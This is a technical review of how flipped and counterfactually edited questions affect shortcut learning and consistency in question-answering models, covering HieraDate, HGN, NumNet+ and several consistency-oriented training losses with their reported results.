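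Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate the problem with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four phrases, and will get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

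Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination of features would leave nothing to learn. In comparison questions, for example, the deciding word and the order of the dates together determine the answer, so the only way to make that combination uninformative would be to give half the questions the wrong answer.

Someone therefore has to decide which combinations a model should use. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this decision requires knowledge of the task, because correlations alone are not enough to make it. In a fully flipped dataset, none of the deciding word, the order of the dates or the order of the names predicts the answer on its own. Yet the answer changes when the word or the dates change, but not when the order of the names does.

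### Edits may teach a model to ignore what they leave alone

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, accept that edits teach a model to use the features they change, but argue that edits can also make the model ignore other features it needs.

In one of their examples, a picture caption describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that "the two children near the lady are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", and the sentence now contradicts the caption. The pair shows that the verb matters. But "two", like a shortcut, appears in both versions with opposite labels, so a model trained only on this pair could learn to ignore it, even though it is useful. The model would then miss the contradiction if someone changed "two" to "three".

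Joshi and He explain this with a linear model that has useful features, whose relationship to the label stays the same, and spurious features, whose relationship to the label can change. If the edits change all the useful features, the trained model gives the spurious ones no weight, as intended. If the edits change only some of the useful features, the model gives no weight to the useful features left unchanged.

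Let *m* be the share of the useful signal that the edits change. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from a model that uses all the useful features and nothing else. With their choice of scales, and test data in which the spurious features are pure noise, a model trained without edits has an error of 1/6. A model trained with partial edits has an error of

1/2 − *m* / (1 + *m*)

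The error is 0.30 if the edits cover a quarter of the signal and 0.06 if they cover four-fifths. Partial edits are worse than none when *m* is below 1/2. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but their derivation omits a term for the relationship between the changed and unchanged features. With that term included, their objection still holds, but for a narrower range of cases.

They then tested the idea on SNLI. They sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of one type. For comparison, they trained it on a similar number of unedited examples. The table shows accuracy on four types of edit, averaged over five runs.

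| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantities changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| With word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| With insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on each type of edit improved results on tests of the same type and hurt them on the others. The largest loss, 14 points on negation, comes from a test set of only 80 examples, but the rest of the table shows the same pattern. Training on a broader category, in which workers replaced whole phrases, carried over better to other types.

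The results were milder on BoolQ's yes/no questions, which are closer to flipped questions. Of the 9,427 training examples, 683 were edits. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9%. It lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases by two to three points, which is close to the variation between runs. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested.

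The share of edits in the training data probably matters a lot. Joshi and He repeated the SNLI experiment with 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits, and the harm largely disappeared. A model trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negation, the same as the model trained without edits. Flipped questions made up about 4% of Asai and Hajishirzi's HotpotQA training data, so they are unlikely to have suppressed shortcuts much.

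Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. SNLI's workers often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", and negation predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the unedited data. On examples from another dataset that contained negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with unedited training data to 55.7% with edits.

Joshi and He mainly recommend making the edits more varied. When they kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, accuracy on a different dataset rose. Simply collecting more edits did not work as well. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better results than edited data on that dataset. They suggest having a language model propose changes to different parts of a text while people supply the labels, or changing the training method so that a model relies less on the edited features.

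Later work supports the case for varied edits. *PairCFR* (2024) reports that a model generalized better as the number of differently edited versions of each SNLI example rose from one to four. The model also did better on other datasets than one trained on three times as much unedited data. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), training on machine-written film reviews with looser, more extensive changes worked better than training on crowd workers' minimal edits for most of the other review datasets tested.

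The objection applies less directly to flipped questions than to film reviews or captions. A model can infer a review's verdict from a single word such as "awful", but it can't tell from "later" alone who was born later. It still needs the dates or a stand-in for them, such as the order of the names.

A shortcut is more likely to survive if it depends on ignoring a word that a flip never changes, such as "born". If most of the training questions are about births, a model could ignore the verb and compare the first date in each article, which is usually a birth date. It would answer both versions of a birth question correctly and fail on questions about deaths. Changing "born" to "died" would expose the mistake, but a program can't get the new answer by switching to the other name, because the person born first may or may not have died first.

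## What happened when born-first and born-later questions were added to three benchmarks?

Ho and colleagues added HieraDate to the training data for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and DROP. Scores on the benchmarks' own questions barely changed, while scores on flipped questions rose by 1.4 to 23.2 points. But most of the added questions were not flipped, and one of the models did no better than chance after training only on pairs.

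### Four kinds of question

Each example in HieraDate starts with a main question, such as "Who was born first, George Washington or Lawrence Washington?" The other questions test the steps needed to answer it. Extraction questions ask for the dates ("When was Lawrence Washington born?"). Reasoning questions supply the dates and ask only for the comparison ("Does February 22, 1732 come before 1718?", then the same question with "after"). The flipped question, which Ho and colleagues call the robustness question, asks who was born later.

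Questions about who lived longer need more steps. The model has to find four dates, work out two ages and compare them, so these examples have four extraction questions and three reasoning questions, two of which are about a person's age at death.

| Question type | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 8,745 | 549 | 549 |
| Extraction | 21,340 | 1,346 | 1,346 |
| Reasoning | 19,415 | 1,222 | 1,222 |
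| Flip | 8,745 | 549 | 549 |

All the training examples come from 2WikiMultiHopQA. About a tenth of the development and test examples come from HotpotQA and the rest from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question came with only the two passages needed to answer it. The usual setup is harder, because HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA supply ten passages, most of them irrelevant.

### The two models

The first model, HGN, comes from *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) and was designed for HotpotQA. HGN runs the question and the selected passages through RoBERTa together. It then builds a graph that links the question to the passages, their sentences and the people and things they name. Information passes along the links, and the model answers with a span of text, "yes" or "no". It has no component for arithmetic, and its graph doesn't record which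 of two dates is earlier.

The second model, NumNet+, does have a built-in way to compare numbers. *NumNet* (Ran, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes its predecessor, which puts every number in the question and passage into a graph, with an arrow from each number to every smaller one. For the Washington question, the graph already records that 1732 is greater than 1718. The model still has to learn which man goes with which year, and whether the question asks for the larger or the smaller. It can copy a span of text, count, or add and subtract numbers, but it can't answer yes or no. The code repository, *NumNet+*, combines this design with RoBERTa-large, the larger of RoBERTa's two standard versions.

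Neither model could handle every reasoning question, so HGN trained on the 15,565 yes/no ones and NumNet+ on the 3,850 about ages. The full training set therefore had 54,395 questions for HGN and 42,680 for NumNet+.

### Flips were no harder than the originals

Ho and colleagues first tested models that had not trained on HieraDate. HGN had learned from HotpotQA, and NumNet+ from DROP.

| Model | Main questions, EM / F1 | Flips, EM / F1 |
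|---|---|---|
| HGN | 66.9 / 76.2 | 72.0 / 81.6 |
| NumNet+ | 67.9 / 71.6 | 69.6 / 71.9 |

HGN did about five points better on the flips than on the main questions, and NumNet+ did about equally well on both. SAE, another model designed for HotpotQA, had an F1 of 77.8 on each. Ho and colleagues attribute this to the similar patterns of the main and flipped questions. Flipping "born later" gives "born first", so when a dataset contains both phrases, the flipped questions are mostly like those already in it. HGN had probably been trained on similar wording too, because Ho and colleagues had derived 2WikiMultiHopQA's comparison templates from HotpotQA's training questions.

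These scores also show that HGN did not always ignore the deciding word. If it had, its two EM scores could have added up to at most 100. They add up to 138.8, so it answered both questions correctly in at least 38.8% of pairs.

This result looks very different from that of Min and colleagues, whose BERT model did much worse on inverted questions than on the originals. One likely reason is that their model processed each passage separately and took the answer from the passage that seemed most likely to contain one, so it could not compare the two birth dates. HGN processes both passages together. Min and colleagues also inverted many kinds of comparison, while HieraDate covers only dates.

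A later experiment also found a large drop. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained a model called BigBird on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its F1 was 77.9 on ordinary questions and 46.1 on altered ones. The drop can't be attributed to flips alone, because the altered set combined flipped comparisons with questions that asked for only one step of a longer chain, and the overall score does not separate the two.

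One of their examples shows a clear failure on a flipped question, which asked which of two silent films had the director who was born later. A version of the model trained to list the facts it needed, along with its answer, correctly gave both directors and their birth dates, in 1890 and 1865. It then chose the film by the director born in 1865. Training the model to produce such facts raised its scores on ordinary questions but not on altered ones.

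HGN had a similar problem with HieraDate's reasoning questions, scoring 53.1% on the yes/no comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. In one example, a model answered "yes" both when asked whether May 12, 1990 comes before July 12, 1637 and when asked whether it comes after. These before/after questions are also flipped pairs, so HGN's ability to tell "born first" from "born later" did not carry over to a differently worded comparison.

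Correct answers to main questions can also be misleading. In another example, a model correctly answered that Ross Story died later than Oliver Unger, but gave Story's date of death for both men when asked when each died.

### Adding HieraDate to the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues then trained each model on a benchmark's own training set, with and without HieraDate added. The table gives the F1 scores for both versions, each averaged over two runs.

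| Model and benchmark | Benchmark's own questions | HieraDate main questions | HieraDate flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGN, HotpotQA | 81.1 → 81.4 | 76.3 → 84.9 | 79.7 → 81.2 |
| HGN, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 74.2 → 75.3 | 76.7 → 85.3 | 77.4 → 82.2 |
| NumNet+, DROP | 82.1 → 82.1 | 69.1 → 95.4 | 71.4 → 94.5 |

The first column shows that the extra data did no harm. It could not have shown much benefit, because few benchmark questions are about dates of birth and death. The search for HieraDate's phrases found 119 questions among the 7,405 in HotpotQA's development set, or 1.6%. If HGN's F1 on those questions rose from 76 to 100, its overall score would rise by only 0.4 points.

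Such questions are more common in 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they make up 984 of the 12,576 development questions. If HGN improved on these as much as it did on HieraDate's main questions, the overall F1 would rise by about 0.7 points. That is most of the increase in the table, so there is little sign of a wider improvement in reading.

The increase on flips is hard to interpret for HotpotQA. HGN averaged 79.7 before the addition and 81.2 after it, but the HotpotQA-trained HGN in the earlier test scored 81.6. The two versions that never trained on HieraDate therefore differed by 1.9 points, more than the apparent gain of 1.5 points from training on it.

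The 4.9-point increase for 2WikiMultiHopQA is more convincing, but the score on the main questions rose by 8.6 points. Ho and colleagues took most of the main questions they added from the benchmark's own training set, so the improvement must have come largely from the other types of question, from repeated training on the same questions, or from training with two passages instead of ten.

NumNet+ improved most, by 23.2 points on flips and 26.3 on main questions. Its original training data, DROP, differed most from HieraDate because each DROP question comes with a single passage. Before training on HieraDate, NumNet+ scored 1.3 EM but 47.9 F1 on the extraction questions, which suggests that it often returned only part of a date. Training on HieraDate raised the F1 to 97.8. Some of the improvement on flips may also come from learning the dataset's format.

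The bigger problem is that flips made up only 16% of the questions Ho and colleagues added to HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA (8,745 of 54,395) and 20% of the 42,680 they added to DROP. The results show that HieraDate as a whole helped models answer flipped date questions, but not how much of the improvement came from the flips.

### Separating the flips from the other questions

In another experiment, which comes closer to an answer, Ho and colleagues trained both models on different combinations of HieraDate's questions, without adding a benchmark's training set. The table shows F1 on the main questions and the flips. The NumNet+ runs used a version of the dataset with years instead of full dates in its reasoning questions.

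| Training questions | HGN, main | HGN, flips | NumNet+, main | NumNet+, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main only | 77.1 | 75.5 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| Main, extraction | 78.4 | 78.2 | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| Main, reasoning | 79.1 | 76.6 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Main, flips | 81.0 | 78.0 | 48.5 to 53.0 | 44.8 to 50.4 |
| Main, extraction, reasoning | 80.0 | 78.4 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| All four | 82.7 | 78.6 | 94.9 | 94.0 |

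The last two rows best isolate the effect of the flips. Adding flips to the other three types of question raised NumNet+'s score from 88.9 to 94.0 on flips and from 92.0 to 94.9 on main questions. On a test set of 549 questions, those gains equal about 28 and 16 more correct answers, respectively.

Without any flips in its training data, NumNet+ scored 71.9 on them after training on DROP, 82.9 after training on HieraDate's main questions alone, and 88.9 with the extraction and reasoning questions included. This suggests that flips accounted for only about 5 points of the roughly 23-point increase in the DROP experiment. The comparison is rough because that experiment's training data also included DROP's own questions.

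With flips added, HGN's score rose from 80.0 to 82.7 on the main questions, a gain of about 15 questions, but only from 78.4 to 78.6 on the flips, a gain of one question. If flips had mainly taught HGN to use the deciding word, one would expect its score on the flips to have risen at least as much.

One possible explanation is that HGN had already been trained on a similar contrast, though learning to reverse "before" and "after" between two stated dates didn't help it much with "first" and "later" between two people. Its reasoning questions included 6,820 pairs that differed only in "before" and "after". After training on these alongside the main questions, HGN scored 99.8 on such questions, but its F1 on flips was only 76.6, about a point higher than with the main questions alone.

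HGN's results also depend on the measure. On flips, HGN trained on all four types had a higher EM than the HotpotQA-trained model (76.7 compared with 72.0) but a lower F1 (78.6 compared with 81.6). The HotpotQA-trained model must have received a lot of partial credit, perhaps for giving the right person's name incompletely. Training on HieraDate may have taught HGN to copy names in full without making it better at choosing the right person.

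Small differences in the table may be due to chance. With 549 test questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points from the choice of questions alone, and most rows seem to come from a single run. NumNet+'s 5-point increase is more likely to be real than any of HGN's smaller ones.

Adding flips also made the training set bigger. Ho and colleagues did not try adding 8,745 new main questions instead, which would have shown whether flips helped more than ordinary date questions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton ran this kind of comparison with their film reviews, which makes their result easier to interpret.

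The remaining errors were mostly about lifespans. After training on all four types, NumNet+ correctly answered 98.1% of the flipped questions about a single date of birth or death, but only 79.8% of those about who "lived shorter". The lifespan questions make up less than a quarter of the test set but account for 25 of the 33 mistakes. The main questions show much the same gap, so the awkward phrase is probably not the cause, and flipping a question does not help a model work out ages.

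### Why did NumNet+ fail on pairs alone?

In the fourth row of the table, adding flips to the main questions raised HGN's scores on both, but lowered NumNet+'s from 84.6 to about 50 on the main questions and from 82.9 to about 47 on the flips. Ho and colleagues ran NumNet+ three times because these scores were so different from the rest, and it scored poorly each time.

They conjecture that the model was confused because the two questions in each example are opposites, but they say they have not fully investigated the cause.

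The rest of the experiment rules out the simplest version of this idea. The two questions in each pair don't contradict each other, since each has its own correct answer. HGN improved after training on the same 17,490 questions. NumNet+ got its best scores in the table when Ho and colleagues trained it on the same pairs along with the extraction and reasoning questions. It also did well when they added all of HieraDate to DROP. Opposite questions are therefore harmful only in some conditions, which the conjecture leaves unspecified.

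A modified version fits better. The questions in a pair conflict for a model that has not yet learned to use the deciding word, because the same passages and names seem to call for two different answers. If most main questions ask who was born or died first, a model trained on them alone can make early progress by favoring the earlier date. That no longer works once every question is paired with its flipped version. The model's predictions then can't improve until it uses the deciding word and the dates together, which it may never learn to do.

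The other types of question could help the model past this point. Extraction questions teach it to connect each person with a date, and questions about ages require it to use two dates from the same passage. The model then only has to learn from the pairs which date goes with "first" and which with "later". Ho and colleagues did not train on pairs plus only one of these types, so we can't tell from their results which of them prevented the failure.

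This kind of stalled training also happens without flipped questions. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) studied fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model on a specific task. Some runs on a two-way classification task ended no better than always choosing the most common answer. Their training loss stayed close to 0.69 nats, the loss from giving both answers equal probability. The signal that adjusts the model had almost vanished in its lower layers, so those layers hardly changed.

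Mosbach and colleagues found these failures in the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. NumNet+ contains RoBERTa-large, so it may well be vulnerable too. But bad luck alone is unlikely to explain three failures in a row. If one run in five failed at random, the chance of that would be less than 1%. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, because NumNet+ trained successfully on half as many questions when it was given only the main ones. The pairs must have made failure much more likely.

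Ho and colleagues do not report the training loss, which would help settle the matter. If the loss stayed near the level of guessing, the model never learned to tell the questions apart. If it fell while the test scores remained at 50, the model probably memorized the training answers. In the first case, it would be worth taking smaller steps at the start and training for longer, which Mosbach and colleagues recommend because it made their training more reliable. Another option is to change the training objective to link the two questions in each pair, which NumNet+ treated as separate examples.

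For the three failed runs, the F1 scores on main questions and flips add up to 94.7, 99.0 and 98.2. A total near 100 could come from a model that always gives the same name for both questions or from one that guesses separately each time, and only pair consistency would distinguish the two.

### Dates, repeated phrases and the missing pair score

HieraDate covers one subject and two operations, comparison and subtraction. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest extending the approach to the numerical questions in DROP. The flipped questions in the training and test sets also use the same short table of phrases. A model that learned how to handle "born later" could score well on the test and still fail when asked which person was younger.

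The test can't detect shortcuts in the passages either, since both questions in a pair use the same passages. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, the facts needed for a comparison are usually in the first sentence of each passage. In the 2023 experiment with BigBird, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues broke this pattern by adding two sentences to every passage. F1 on comparison questions fell from 83.7 to 55.5 with one arrangement of the sentences, although the questions and answers had not changed. A model that looks for dates only in the first sentence could get every flip in HieraDate right.

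HGN and NumNet+ are also small and old by current standards, and developers can now put the rule for comparing dates in a language model's prompt. The prompt for *DeFT-RAG* (2026), a system that splits multi-hop questions into simpler ones, includes instructions to compare years first, then months, then days, and to treat a person born earlier as older. HGN and NumNet+ had to learn both rules from examples.

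Ho and colleagues do not report a joint score, the share of pairs in which a model answers both questions correctly, although Min and colleagues had used one three years earlier. It would be easy to calculate, because the Alab-NII repository stores each main question in the same record as its flip, with both answers. The separate EM scores set limits on it. After training on all four types of question, NumNet+ scored 95.1 on main questions and 94.9 on flips, so its joint score must be between 90.0% and 94.9%. HGN scored 78.9 and 76.7, so its possible range is much wider, from 55.6% to 76.7%.

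## Should the two questions of a pair be trained on separately or together?

Ho and colleagues trained their models on flipped questions as ordinary examples, without linking each one to its original. Two earlier studies also tried training on the two questions together. In both, plain augmentation accounted for most of the improvement in consistency. Linking the questions added almost nothing on HotpotQA in one study and a useful amount in the other, probably because their losses were very different.

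### A penalty for unequal probabilities

Asai and Hajishirzi generated extra training questions from two logical rules. One is the rule for flips, which they call symmetric consistency. The other, transitive consistency, combines two cause-and-effect questions about a passage *p* into a new one:

(*q*₁, *p*, *a*₁) and (*q*₂, *p*, *a*₂) → (*q*₃, *p*, *a*₃)

In WIQA, for instance, one question asks whether a tsunami would make wood more moist, and another asks whether moister wood would mean more weathering. The answer to both is "more". The program combines the two questions into a third, which asks whether a tsunami would mean more weathering, and copies the answer from the weathering question. It does this only if the answer to the tsunami question is "more".

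Adding every generated question could have made the training data too different from the original, so they randomly sampled half of the new questions for WIQA, 80% for QuaRel and 90% for HotpotQA. They drew the sample once, before training. More elaborate ways of choosing the questions worked no better.

They then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Write *p*(*a* | *q*) for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *a* when it reads the question *q* and the passage. If *q*′ is the flip and *a*′ its correct answer, the penalty is

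*L*<sub>sym</sub> = |ln *p*(*a* | *q*) − ln *p*(*a*′ | *q*′)|

The penalty for the transitive rule works the same way, except that it compares the new question with the product of the two probabilities behind it:

*L*<sub>trans</sub> = |ln *p*(*a*₁ | *q*₁) + ln *p*(*a*₂ | *q*₂) − ln *p*(*a*₃ | *q*₃)|

Each penalty has a weight, λ, that sets how much it counts relative to the ordinary loss. Because a model's probabilities mean little early in training, Asai and Hajishirzi introduced the penalties late. For HotpotQA, they trained on the original questions for three epochs (passes through the data), then added the flips and the penalty for three more. The baseline model trained on the original questions for all six epochs.

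The table shows results on the development sets, with accuracy for WIQA and QuaRel and F1 for HotpotQA's comparison questions. The violation rate is in brackets.

| Training | WIQA | QuaRel | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original questions | 74.9 (12.0%) | 81.1 (19.2%) | 75.5 (65.2%) |
| With augmentation | 76.3 (6.0%) | 84.5 (13.5%) | 78.0 (6.3%) |
| With augmentation and penalty | 77.0 (5.8%) | 85.1 (10.3%) | 76.9 (7.2%) |

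Plain augmentation produced nearly all of the improvement. On HotpotQA it cut the violation rate by almost 59 points with only about 4% more training questions. Adding the penalty then made both scores slightly worse. Asai and Hajishirzi do not report how much results vary between runs, so the 1.1-point loss may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The 2.5-point gain on HotpotQA in their introduction comes from the model without the penalty. The "58%" reduction in violations in their abstract is a fall of 58 percentage points, from the model with the penalty.

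The penalty helped a little on the other two datasets, most clearly by reducing violations on QuaRel. On WIQA, the full method reduced violations of the transitive rule from 10.0% to 2.5%, and violations of the flip rule from 13.9% to 8.3%. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) still presents the combination as a way to fix transitivity failures.

WIQA also allowed a test of the penalty alone, because its original training data contained 3,238 symmetric and 4,287 transitive examples. Linking these without adding any questions raised accuracy from 74.9% to 75.8% and lowered violations from 12.0% to 11.4%. The other two datasets had no such examples.

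Augmentation helped most when training data was scarce. Asai and Hajishirzi repeated the experiment with a fifth of each training set:

| Training | WIQA | QuaRel | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original questions | 61.1 | 56.4 | 71.0 |
| With augmentation | 72.1 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| With augmentation and penalty | 73.9 | 70.9 | 71.9 |
| All the original questions, no augmentation | 74.9 | 81.1 | 75.5 |

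They conclude that their method, with a fifth of the data, performs on par with a baseline trained on all of it. That is fair for WIQA, where the gap is one point, but on QuaRel the gap is ten points. A fifth of QuaRel is only about 400 questions, and flipping them does not add the variety that the other 1,600 would.

Some of these gains might come from having more text to train on. Asai and Hajishirzi's control for this used paraphrases, made by replacing verbs and adjectives with related words from the WordNet dictionary. The paraphrases had almost no effect on WIQA, but they raised accuracy on QuaRel from 81.1% to 83.3%, about two-thirds of the gain from the logical rules. So on a small dataset, much of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on changing the answer. They didn't run this control on HotpotQA, where the violation rate fell most.

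### Why the penalty did so little

The penalty measures only whether the two correct answers have equal probabilities. It is zero if both probabilities are 0.9, and also if both are 0.01, because ln 0.01 − ln 0.01 = 0. In the second case, the ordinary loss on the two questions is 9.2 nats and still pushes both probabilities up strongly, but the penalty adds nothing to that push.

When there are only two possible answers, a model that gives the correct answer to each question the same probability gets both questions right or both wrong. In HotpotQA, however, an answer can be any run of words in the passages. A model could give each correct answer a probability of 0.01 and name the same irrelevant magazine both times. The penalty would be zero because the two probabilities are equal, even though the model would be contradicting itself.

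The penalty also adds less than it seems to when the probabilities differ. Suppose the model finds the original question easier, so that *p*(*a* | *q*) is the larger of the two. If both questions are in the training data and count equally, the ordinary loss and the penalty add up to

−(1 − λ) ln *p*(*a* | *q*) − (1 + λ) ln *p*(*a*′ | *q*′)

Adding the penalty only changes the weights in the ordinary loss, giving more weight to whichever question has the higher loss. At λ = 0.25, if the flip is the harder question, it counts for 1.25 and the original for 0.75. The penalty doesn't take into account the wrong answer or what distinguishes the two questions. Asai and Hajishirzi set λ to 0.5 or less. With λ above 1, training would lower the probability of the correct answer to the easier question.

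Extra weight on the harder question can still help. In the WIQA example about hearing, the model trained with plain augmentation correctly answered "more" to the original question with a probability of 0.93, but also answered "more" to the flipped question with a probability of 0.72. After training with the penalty, it answered "less" to the flipped question with a probability of 0.89.

### What happens when the two questions arrive far apart

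Dua and colleagues argue that adding the altered questions to the training data as separate examples gives only a weak and indirect signal, because the two questions of a pair are likely to appear far apart in training. In their example, the original question is whether Marsilea or Brabejum is the genus with more species, and the altered question is which has fewer.

Suppose a model gives both plants equal probability for both questions. Training on the original raises the probability of "Marsilea", normally by teaching the model both to favor Marsilea in general and to favor it when the question contains "more". If the flip comes later, perhaps after thousands of other questions, training on it has to undo the general preference and can strengthen the model's use of the word. If both questions are in the same update, their effects on the general preference cancel out immediately, and the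 model learns only to use the word.

Over a full pass through the data, the training updates add up to about the same total change in the model either way, so one wouldn't expect the order of the questions to make a huge difference. *PairCFR* tested this with film reviews and sentence pairs. It trained four models on human-edited examples, either shuffling them or keeping each original and its edits in the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update), then averaged each model's accuracy over several other datasets.

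Keeping the examples together without changing the loss raised the averages for film reviews by 0.2 to 0.6 points. For sentence pairs, it raised three of the four averages by 0.3 to 2.1 points and lowered the fourth, T5's. RoBERTa had the 2.1-point gain, most of which came from a single dataset about negation.

Results improved when *PairCFR* added a contrastive loss. A model represents each text as a vector, a long list of numbers. The contrastive loss trains the model to give similar vectors to texts with the same label and dissimilar vectors to texts with different labels, including an original and its edit. Of the four conditions, every model did best with this loss and the pairs kept together, scoring 0.8 to 3.0 points above ordinary training on shuffled examples. Larger batches helped up to a point. In a very large batch, the edited version is only one of many texts with a different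 label, and *PairCFR* suggests that this dilutes the information in the edit.

### Unlikelihood training and contrastive estimation

Dua and colleagues changed the loss too, but they worked with the probabilities of answers instead of internal vectors. Let *q*₁ be the question with "more" and *q*₂ the question with "less", and let A be Marsilea and B Brabejum. The correct answers are A for *q*₁ and B for *q*₂. The ordinary loss for the pair is

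−ln *p*(A | *q*₁) − ln *p*(B | *q*₂)

It raises the probability of the correct answers but does not single out any wrong answer. Dua and colleagues used T5, which writes its answer word by word and could in principle write anything, so the other plant is one of a vast number of alternatives.

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for the specific wrong answer:

−ln(1 − *p*(B | *q*₁)) − ln(1 − *p*(A | *q*₂))

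Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2020 to stop language models from repeating themselves. For that purpose, it penalizes words the model has already written (*Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, 2021). Dua and colleagues instead penalize the answer to the other question in the pair.

Contrastive estimation trains a model to score the correct combination of question and answer higher than a few chosen alternatives. Smith and Eisner developed it in 2005 to learn grammatical structure from unlabelled text. Dua and colleagues adapted it to reading comprehension in five ways, which differ in the alternatives they use.

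The answer-conditional loss compares the two answers to the same question:

−ln [*p*(A | *q*₁) / (*p*(A | *q*₁) + *p*(B | *q*₁))] − ln [*p*(B | *q*₂) / (*p*(A | *q*₂) + *p*(B | *q*₂))]

The question-conditional loss keeps the answer fixed and compares the two questions. It asks, in effect, which question "Marsilea" answers:

−ln [*p*(A | *q*₁) / (*p*(A | *q*₁) + *p*(A | *q*₂))] − ln [*p*(B | *q*₂) / (*p*(B | *q*₁) + *p*(B | *q*₂))]

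The two-way loss adds these together. The full-partition loss puts both wrong combinations in each denominator:

−ln [*p*(A | *q*₁) / (*p*(A | *q*₁) + *W*)] − ln [*p*(B | *q*₂) / (*p*(B | *q*₂) + *W*)], where *W* = *p*(B | *q*₁) + *p*(A | *q*₂)

The joint loss treats the two correct combinations as a set. There are four combinations of question and answer, and so six ways of choosing two of them. If *S* is the sum of the six products, the loss is

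−ln [*p*(A | *q*₁) *p*(B | *q*₂) / *S*]

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4 for *q*₁, and gives each of them 0.5 for *q*₂, so that it favors the correct answer to one question and neither answer to the other. The two fractions in the question-conditional loss are 0.6/1.1 = 0.55 and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the loss is 0.61 + 0.59, or 1.19 nats after rounding. In the joint loss, the correct product is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the six products add up to 1.49, so the loss is −ln 0.20, or 1.60 nats.

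The last column of the table shows what happens if all four probabilities are ten times smaller because the model puts the other 90% on different answers, such as "water ferns".

| Loss | Worked pair | Probabilities ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 5.81 |
| Asai and Hajishirzi's penalty, before weighting | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.20 | 0.09 |
| Answer-conditional | 1.20 | 1.20 |
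| Question-conditional | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Two-way | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Full partition | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Joint | 1.60 | 1.60 |

When A and B are the only possible answers, lowering the probability of the wrong answer is the same as raising the probability of the right one. The unlikelihood and answer-conditional losses are therefore identical to the ordinary loss, and adding either one only doubles the weight on the pair.

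The losses differ once other answers are possible. In the last column, the unlikelihood loss is close to zero because the wrong plant is already improbable, even though the right one is hardly more probable. Dua and colleagues identify this as one of the loss's two drawbacks, since it takes probability away from the wrong answer without necessarily giving it to the right one. The other drawback is that the loss has no obvious way to compare questions.

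All the contrastive losses stay the same in the last column because they depend only on ratios. They still train the model to choose between the two plants, but they don't penalize it for answering "water ferns". Dua and colleagues found that contrastive estimation alone did much worse than ordinary training, so they added it to the ordinary loss with equal weight.

The question-conditional loss most directly addresses the fault that flips expose. A model that ignores "more" and "less" gives Marsilea the same probability for both questions. Both fractions are then one half, and the loss is 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats, however well the model otherwise reads the passages. The model can lower the loss only by using the changed word. In the worked example, the loss is slightly below 1.39 nats, because the word changes each plant's probability by only 0.1.

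### Results on comparison questions

Dua and colleagues first trained the large version of T5 on HotpotQA's comparison questions with the ordinary loss. They then continued training with flips and one of the other losses. Continuing with the original questions and the ordinary loss never improved the model, so extra training time doesn't explain the results.

The published version of the paper uses two test sets. One is a tenth of the comparison questions from HotpotQA's training set, held back from training. The other is the comparison questions in HotpotQA's official development set.

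| Training | Held-back questions, EM | Pair consistency | Official set, EM / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8 | 51.2 | 70.8 / 77.9 |
| Plain augmentation | 84.9 | 76.7 | 73.9 / 80.7 |
| Unlikelihood | 87.1 | 85.4 | 74.3 / 82.3 |
| Answer-conditional | 87.4 | 85.7 | 75.7 / 83.2 |
| Question-conditional | 88.3 | 87.3 | 77.1 / 84.3 |
| Two-way | 87.9 | 83.9 | 74.1 / 81.8 |
| Full partition | 87.2 | 85.9 | 75.8 / 83.5 |
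| Joint | 88.3 | 87.0 | 76.8 / 83.8 |

In their preprint, Dua and colleagues reported very similar F1 scores for the official set: 77.7 for ordinary training, 80.6 for augmentation, 82.4 for unlikelihood and 84.7 for the question-conditional loss. The pair consistencies were the same except for unlikelihood, which was 85.8 instead of 85.4.

The preprint listed those consistencies beside the exact-match scores for the official set, which can't be right. A model with a consistency of 85.8% must get at least 85.8% of the paired originals right. About 93% of the questions had a pair, so its exact-match score must be at least about 80%, but the preprint gives 75.1%. The consistencies fit the held-back questions in the published version and probably come from there.

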